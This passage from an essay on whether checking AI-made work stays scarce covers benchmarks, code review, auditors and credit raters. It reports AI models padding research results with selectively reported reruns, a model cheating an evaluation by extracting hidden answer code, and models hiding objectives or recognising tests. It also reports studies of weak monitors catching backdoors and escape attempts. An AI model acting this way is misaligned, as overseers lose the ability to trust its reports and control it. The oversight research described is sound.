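Even if only three statements in a hundred are weak, they can make up a large share of what an AI system proves, because it will prove the easy ones first. If it can prove half of the weak statements and only 2% of the other 97, about 44% of its proofs will be of weak statements. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, also predicts that misstated conjectures will be easier to resolve. But it reports that human reviewers examined all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system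 had resolved and found none misstated, so the problem need not be that severe in practice.

The best reply is that a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and that independent people can write it before the proof exists, so they can't adjust it to suit the proof. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was announced, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. OpenAI used another of the collection's statements for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only details such as names and notation. The collection's maintainers run AI provers on all of it, and when they inspect the results they mostly find faulty statements. The bank could similarly ask an AI system to find a way of paying twice without breaking the supplier's rule.

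Formal verification still needs someone who knows what the formal statement should say. The person who runs the Erdős website is also an author of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that includes a Lean statement of each conjecture. The bank would need someone who knows that builders reissue invoices. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions in one survey of Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and presents Lean proofs as the solution. Lean would expose faulty reasoning, but it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

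### Secrets and open checks

Some of what verifiers need to see, such as a model's weights, could do damage if it leaked. If each verifier has a 1% chance of a leak each year, 20 independent verifiers have an 18% chance of at least one leak a year. The 1% is invented, but every additional person who holds a secret adds some risk. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem for calculations that everyone can specify in advance, but they are little help to a tester who needs to explore the model and follow up on whatever looks odd.

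Test questions also lose value once they are public. Esposito and Zhang distinguish two kinds of openness. Item-level transparency means publishing the questions themselves. Procedural transparency means publishing who runs the benchmark, how they choose the evaluators and write the questions, how they test for leaks into training data, and when they retire old questions. Esposito and Zhang describe the effect with a simple equation:

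*next period's validity = (1 − depreciation) × this period's validity + renewal*

Validity here means how well the benchmark distinguishes between leading models. A benchmark loses validity faster when its questions are public. Publishing the procedures, however, makes the benchmark's owner more accountable, which improves how the questions are renewed. If new questions add 20 points of validity a year, a benchmark that loses 20% of its validity each year will settle at 100 points, and one that loses 50% because its questions are public will settle at 40.

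Esposito and Zhang assume that published questions end up in training data and that published procedures make a benchmark better, but they do not estimate the size of either effect. The first assumption is plausible. It is less clear that published procedures help much, since an owner could follow them faithfully and still choose questions that favour one developer. Esposito and Zhang concede that transparency is a weak tool by itself, and they also want the body that runs the benchmark to be independent of the companies it tests.

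Their compromise makes distributed verification harder, because outsiders can't repeat a test if its questions stay secret. They can examine the owner's description of how the test works, but they have to trust the result. Esposito and Zhang add that a small number of organisations produce most of the leading benchmarks, and that most of these organisations are tied to the developers they evaluate through employment, funding or access.

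*Formal Conjectures* argues that secret test sets hinder open research, and offers an alternative. Many of its published statements are problems that nobody is known to have solved, so there is no known answer to leak, and Lean can check any proposed proof. Such a test still shrinks as problems are solved. Of 100 open problems that the maintainers set aside for comparing AI systems, 17 are no longer open, including three that mathematicians turned out to have settled already. The approach also requires an easy way to check answers. The bank could publish its rule about invoices and invite anyone to break it, but it could hardly publish the known weaknesses of its fraud filter.

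### One accountable verifier

These difficulties make a reasonable case for giving the work to one well-funded body. It could pay its staff whether or not they found a fault, and plant faults to keep them attentive. It wouldn't have to pay five firms to read the same change. It could deliberately combine methods that fail in different ways, whereas five firms might all buy the same leading model. It could also employ the experts who know what a statement should contain, and would need to trust fewer people with secrets.

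Esposito and Zhang come close to this position. They want governments to fund evaluation institutes comparable to NIST, the American standards agency, or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The law would protect these institutes from the companies they evaluate, and each would have a programme to recruit and pay the best evaluators. But they refer to institutes in the plural, and they want researchers, campaigners and rival developers to have enough information to challenge claims based on a benchmark.

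Relying on one verifier creates a single point of failure. Suppose a verifier has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure, such as a break-in or a faulty method that lets dangerous code through. If one verifier covers all banks, there is a 2% chance each year that they are all exposed at once. If ten verifiers each cover a tenth of the banks, the average number of exposed banks is the same, but the chance that half or more are exposed together is less than one in a million. The financial system could probably cope much better with trouble at a tenth of its banks than at all of them. This advantage depends on the verifiers failing independently, and it would largely disappear if they all relied on the same AI model.

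A sole verifier is also hard to replace. Browser makers could stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates because websites could get new ones from dozens of other companies. If the only body that approves banking software failed, the authorities would have to keep accepting its approvals or stop banks from changing their software.

A government could reduce this risk by letting outsiders recheck a random sample of the verifier's approvals. If 2% of the approved changes were faulty, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. This would cost far less than checking everything twice, but the outsiders would need access to the code, and their pay should not depend on finding a fault. They would also need to use different methods from the verifier, or they might miss the same faults.

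## Does checking AI stay scarcer than making it?

The bank's verifiers, whether one or twenty, have power over it only while checking is scarce. Catalini and colleagues largely assume in their model that it stays scarce, so the argument needs measurements. These can be hard to interpret. If a company checks a smaller share of its AI-written code than it used to, it may be short of reviewers, or its managers may have decided that the code needs less checking. The evidence also differs widely between software, scientific research and the testing of AI systems.

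### Software

The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at a mid-sized customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged into the shared code. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

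The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. If the percentages cover the same period, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people did more careful checking than before, but the number without any human review grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

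He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, which often means something went wrong, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence that automated review can replace some human review. But a security hole might go unnoticed for months, and He and colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so it is probably not typical.

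Each change seems to have become only a little harder to check. At this company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size that month. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code. Neither figure measures hours of work, but they suggest that reviewers are short of time mainly because AI produces so many changes, rather than because each one takes much longer to check.

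Human review is less common in open-source projects, where much of it is voluntary. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had a visible human review. Some maintainers will have read a change without commenting.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on all changes in early 2024, before agents were in use. But they were also writing 54% fewer on changes that showed no sign of AI. The volume of AI code may leave reviewers less time to review any change, or they may have become used to lighter review.

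Far fewer studies measure how many faults reviewers miss. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them that AI had written it made no clear difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they demand more evidence for AI-authored changes, and 44% would block a change they were unsure about if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. Reviewers with a long queue may be less strict in practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a single comment, even as the total tripled.

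The bank could rely more on automatic tests, but it should be careful about letting AI write them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that AI-written tests may run and pass yet be worse at finding faults than tests written by people.

### Research

If AI proposes hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, research delays may move to later stages, such as experiments and checking. But a shortage of laboratory time is different from a shortage of people who can tell whether an AI's work is sound.

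AI can make its results harder to check by reporting them badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI gave to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, without internet access, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and it had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, and Fable's produced no gain. Sol's figure fell to 15% once Epoch AI allowed for how much the method slowed down training.

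Fable and Sol both wrote up their results in a way that made them look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable described its reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Little in either write-up was false, so a reader could have confirmed nearly every sentence and still been misled. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result, though they had the models' transcripts, which are a fuller record than most human scientists leave.

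In theoretical physics, AI has helped correct the experts who set its test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations and at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem.

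This does shift checking to machines, because a second solution used to take an expert up to a day and now costs very little. But Astra only solved the problems. Somebody found the errors by comparing two answers and working out which was right. If Astra and the expert had made the same mistake, the comparison would not have revealed it.

AI also checks things that people used to skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which human reviewers seldom do because it takes so long. But the scientists had to decide whether the AI's criticisms were correct. One used Claude Code, another AI system, to check. A second scientist thought a criticism was right but couldn't be sure without having read all the code.

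Even excellent reviewers might have to wait a long time to check a big scientific theory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives some examples in *What I've been thinking about this weekend*. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because they did not see the stars shift as the Earth moved. Astronomers did not measure that shift until 1838. In 1846 they found Neptune by working out what could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but similar reasoning about Mercury led them to look for a planet that does not exist. A commenter replies that AI could develop many more theories until only a measurement is missing. That would be useful, but it would also leave more theories waiting for measurements.

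### Testing the most advanced systems

People who test new AI models before release say they are short of time and money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

Harder tests also cost more to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, has been asked to build a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

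METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, has a similar problem. It measures how long a task AI can complete by comparing models with people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so it has to build new ones as models improve. If METR paid three people $100 an hour each to do each of 100 tasks, eight-hour tasks would cost $240,000 and month-long tasks of 160 hours would cost $4.8 million. For comparison, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

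Some models make checking harder by cheating. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

Judging whether a model is safe is harder still. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities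 and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would miss a higher risk, hiring more people to apply them would not make the result much more reassuring.

Giving evaluators more access can ease the scarcity. For a separate review in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese article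 *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026). Part of the scarcity therefore comes from developers' choices, since they can grant access much faster than anyone can train new evaluators.

Testers could not verify some claims about a model even if they had unlimited time with it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put limits on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout the tests leaves the same record as a model without one, so a pass gives the bank no evidence about which kind it has.

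This argument applies fully only to a model that never reveals its objective in a test. If a model did so in one test out of every 1,000, then 5,000 tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognise when they are in a test, which makes reliable concealment easier.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. One tool is a linear probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% error rate could create a lot of work when deception is rare. If 1,000 out of a million responses are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 950 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so someone would have to review about eleven flagged responses to find each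 deceptive one. Outside evaluators also rarely get the access that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing safety is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. Funding more testers would not quickly remove this kind of scarcity, because it comes from a lack of knowledge about what to test.

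### AI as the checker

If human checkers are scarce, an obvious response is to use AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a review of the company's risk assessment by its model Claude. But a model that nobody trusts yet cannot be used to verify itself, so researchers have looked for ways to have a weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, supervise a stronger one.

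*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods for helping an overseer check a model's work. In debate, two strong models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker one judges. This can work because a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has pointed it out. In self-critique, a model criticises its own answers to help the overseer. Prover-verifier games train a strong model to give solutions that a weaker one can check.

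Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful change in a program and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Debate, the Guard judges between two Houdinis.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their enemy.
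- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess:

*chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))*

The gap is the Houdini's rating in the game minus the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time, and if the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 9% of the time. General ability does not translate directly into these ratings. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because its backdoors were more likely to work, though they were no better hidden.

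A chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one, may help. Suppose the final model is 500 points ahead of the first checker in general ability, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the rules favour the Guard by 200 points. If the first checker checks the final model directly, the gap is 300 points and the check succeeds 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the gap at each check is 50 points and each check succeeds 43% of the time, but both have to succeed, so the chain works 18% of the time. With two evenly spaced models in between, each check succeeds 55% of the time, but all three have to succeed, so the chain works 16% of the time.

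Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success with the best chain of checkers for each game, when the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first checker in general ability. It was 52% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10% for Backdoor Code and 9% for Wargames, and it fell further with larger gaps. These are bad odds for controlling a much more capable system this way. But the models are now old, and the games are simple compared with real oversight. For example, the backdoors were often obvious to humans.

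Newer tests of ordinary programming faults are more encouraging. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one textbook bug in each of five short functions, and Claude found all five in every run. Another five functions were wrong only because they broke an industry rule that was not stated in the code. For example, one spread an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%. Ten functions is a very small sample, but the bank's settlement rules are also unstated industry rules.

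*Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven security flaws and asked the AI model that wrote each piece to review it. The models recognised 79% of their own flawed code. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of flaw, caught none. But a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100% on these 89, so the bank would also need to know how often the models raise false alarms. *Vibe Coding* gives an example of false alarms. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but curl's maintainers accepted only one after review.

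An AI checker that misses about a fifth of faults could still help the bank a great deal. In the earlier example, the bank's reviewers could check only 200 of 10,000 changes a week, so 980 of the 1,000 faulty ones went into service. If an AI checker examined all 10,000 changes and caught 79% of the faulty ones, only 210 would go into service.

Catalini and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence. In an extension of their model, the cost to verify is that of a human check or an AI check, whichever is lower, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. The verifiable share then looks high even if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. A reassured bank might use many more changes, and at about 47,000 a week it would again be putting 980 faulty ones into service.

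The warning is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues assume that shared faults do a lot of damage; they do not estimate how much. The bank could also watch for the problem by having its human reviewers spend their time on 200 randomly chosen AI-approved changes, where they would find four or five missed faults a week. They would probably notice within a month or so if the AI checker became much worse, at least for the kinds of fault that people can see. Human checking would still be scarce, but the bank would need much less of it.

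### Whether firms buy enough checking

Firms may also check too little because, as Catalini and colleagues argue, other people often bear much of the damage when unchecked work fails. They add that if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careless sellers can undercut careful ones.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score, such as passing tests without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes.

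Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When they do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the next unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. The agents care partly about profit, so they have a reason to return to useful work. Shared risk weakens this effect. If there is a 10% chance of a loss that destroys half of output, people expect to keep only 95% of profits, but the risk doesn't lower an agent's score from the unauthorised task. Agents then divert a little more effort to that task, which raises the risk again.

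In this model, more checking does not always make people better off. When all firms check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. But Pinter shows that people can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to checking, because this can reduce the shared risk without reducing useful production. A single firm has no reason to make this shift to reduce the shared risk, because it is too small to affect it.

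Both models therefore support the claim that firms acting alone may neglect damage to others, but they imply different remedies. Catalini and colleagues rely heavily on liability, which works best when somebody can trace a loss to the firm that caused it. A loss caused by small diversions at thousands of firms would be very hard to assign to any one of them, so a common rule or a shared fund for checking might work better. Pinter's model is also a reason to ask whether firms have too much AI capacity, as well as too little checking.

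Neither model measures how much checking firms buy. To gauge scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little added danger from shared risk, but an AI model's estimate of how often AI misbehaves is weak evidence. METR's appeals for donations fit the view that checking is undersupplied, since many people benefit from its evaluations without paying for them.

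### What would settle the question

Checking is becoming less scarce where a correct result can be defined exactly, as with machine-checked proofs and textbook bugs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration in AI progress is mainly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically. Much of the new work may therefore be in the areas that are easiest to check. For other software, people have less time to review each change, but it isn't yet clear how much human review adds once AI has reviewed the code. The evidence that checking will stay scarce is better for scientific claims that need slow experiments, and strongest for claims about a model's hidden goals.

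Cheaper checking would not by itself refute the argument. Suppose the cost of making a change fell from $100 to $10 and the cost of checking it fell from $50 to $25. Checking would grow from a third of the total cost to about 70%, and Catalini and colleagues would be right that it had become the bottleneck. Yet a verifier might have less power over the bank than before, because more firms could afford to offer checks at $25 and the bank might do its own.

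A better test would repeat the same trial every six months with the newest models. The organisers would plant faults in a large sample of AI-written changes and compare the cost of producing the changes with the cost of having a team of people and AI checkers find 95% of the faults, including time spent on false alarms. Most of the software studies so far count reviews, comments and reversals, but the number of faults there were to find is unknown. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the organisers would also have to follow some real changes until their faults came to light. For the bank's loan code, that would take about three years.

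## Do verifiers rule those they check, or serve them?

Scarce checking gives verifiers little power if they depend on the firms they check. Auditors have a long record of capture, which means serving the interests of those they are supposed to examine. If AI verifiers are captured too, the bank has little reason to fear that an auditor will block a good model for selfish reasons, and more reason to fear that it will approve a bad one because the supplier pays the fee. The history of credit ratings and company audits supports this objection, but it also shows that verifiers with little power over their clients can still have power over everyone else.

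### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually on a scale with AAA at the top. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that ratings were valuable mainly because regulations required them. American regulators had restricted banks' purchases of low-rated bonds since the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers had to hold.

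Partnoy calls what the rating agencies sold a "regulatory license". Suppose a pension fund is allowed to buy only bonds with a high rating. Its managers may think the rating is worthless, but they can't buy a bond without it, so any issuer that wants their money has to get one. The agency can charge for access to those buyers no matter how inaccurate its ratings are.

In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan reported in 2010 that where DBRS had rated a bond one notch higher than the other agencies had, the bond's yield fell by about 0.39 percentage points after the recognition. The effect was larger near the cut-off between bonds that many institutions may buy and those they may not. DBRS's ratings were already available to investors, so recognition should have changed little if investors cared only about the information in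 a rating. At least part of the agencies' power therefore came from the rules.

Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, issued well over 90% of credit ratings, and they could seriously harm a company that was not a client. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that the German insurer Hannover Re had declined to pay Moody's for a rating because it already paid two other agencies. Moody's rated it anyway, gave it lower marks over several years, and in 2003 cut its debt to junk status while other agencies still considered it sound. Hannover Re lost about $175 million in market value within hours. This doesn't prove that Moody's was punishing the company, but it shows that a rating agency could do so.

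The same three firms were much more accommodating to the banks that packaged mortgages into securities. A bank that could not get an AAA rating from one agency would go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

Shopping around for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of overrating a security by mistake, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the bank publishes only the best rating, it has a 49% chance of being too high (1 − 0.8³). Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp formalized this argument in 2009 and added that the problem grows as securities become more complex, because honest agencies then disagree more. AI systems are at least as hard to rate as mortgage securities.

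The official American inquiry into the financial crisis reported that Moody's revenue from such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Some of these ratings were honest mistakes, since few modelers took the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices seriously. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang found in 2012 that one leading agency had often given AAA ratings to a larger portion of a security than its own model justified.

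Investors needed a rating from a recognised agency, but issuers could choose which one. This made the agencies powerful as a group, although any one of them could lose a large client to a rival. More competition seems to have made the ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and predicted default less reliably.

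This is a problem for the hope that many verifiers will keep one another in check. With a dozen auditors, no single one can hold up the bank's supplier, but the supplier can pick the most lenient if it gets to choose.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse changed

Auditors of company accounts have a similar weakness, because in practice managers have often had a large say in hiring them. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest audit firms, $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and inflated profits. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients by then.

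A large verifier can have a strong interest in honesty that the people who sign its reports do not share. Economists often expect an auditor's reputation to keep it honest, and Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an excellent one. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for them. But the Houston partners who handled Enron had a great deal to lose if it left. An internal message from early 2001 suggested that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year.

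Andersen's collapse also made the remaining firms harder to replace. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that in 2002 the four largest remaining firms audited 78% of American public companies, and that these clients made 99% of all public companies' sales. A big company that wanted a new auditor might have only one candidate, because two of the other three firms sold it consulting services that would compromise an audit.

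In 2005 KPMG, one of the four big audit firms, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and a period of supervision instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four firms to three. Punishing an earlier captured auditor had made it harder to punish KPMG. The supply of qualified AI evaluators is much smaller, so the authorities might face the same difficulty after the first scandal.

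### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces who carried out and who paid for every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases the developers help fund them. The rest of the outside evaluators' funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties.

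According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public, and how to interpret the results. Most outside evaluations are invited or commissioned by a developer. Kalkar and colleagues might gain from a different system, since they belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, but the contracts that evaluators have described support much of this account.

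In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. This would be a real change, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for its first phase. *Transluce's Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one of the agreements in detail:

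- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected records of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- OpenAI provides computing power and desks but does not pay Transluce.
- Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
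- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce accepts that this falls short of employee-like access. But it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The restriction on internal models seems the most serious, because a developer may not have released its most capable systems.

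Another of the four, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something is missing but not what it is.

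NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may well do so, but it will control the timing. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI had published in September include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for security holes, but it would also let a developer announce a fix before anyone hears about the problem.

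METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined, with much deeper access, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

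Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the secrecy may have been good for safety. But it left outsiders in much the same position as investors before 2008. Outsiders could not check the evidence, so they had to rely on METR, which relied on Anthropic for access. When a developer redacts more, the public has to depend more on the evaluator's word.

METR seems willing to contradict the developers it reviews. Its October and November reviews both disputed parts of Anthropic's risk report. NPR reports that the November review caused concern in the field, and some people used it to call for regulation. These two critical reviews are better evidence of independence than any policy document, but they come from one evaluator and from a period when developers were under heavy public pressure to accept scrutiny.

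### Reputations and personal ties

An auditor deciding whether to hide a fault can compare two amounts:

*hiding a fault pays if the client's future business > chance of exposure × value of the auditor's reputation*

Suppose an auditor finds a fault, and reporting it would lose the auditor a client worth $2 million. If hiding the fault carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would destroy the auditor's reputation, then hiding it is profitable on average for any firm whose reputation is worth less than $20 million. A new firm with a reputation worth $5 million would gain by hiding the fault, while an established firm with a reputation worth $1 billion would risk far too much.

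Langenbucher argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that new specialist firms that check compliance with AI laws have a rational motive to issue overly favourable certificates. These firms may know more about AI than established auditors and law firms do, but they have this motive because they have no reputation from other work to lose.

Langenbucher nevertheless opposes strict liability, which would make these firms pay for failures even if they had been careful. Terms like "fairness" have no settled definition, and the public tends to assume a certificate covers more than it does. Firms at risk of lawsuits they could not reasonably defend against would protect themselves with excessive and inefficient checks. Langenbucher would instead have them publish their methods collectively, and would require accreditation and something like an audit committee between the verifier and its client.

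Few AI evaluators fit the calculation neatly, because many are non-profits and some take no fee from developers, but their ties to the industry are often personal. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, investors' charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations. People who have made money from AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the AI companies were replaced by BP and Shell.

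Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they left the company a month earlier or are discussing a job there. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

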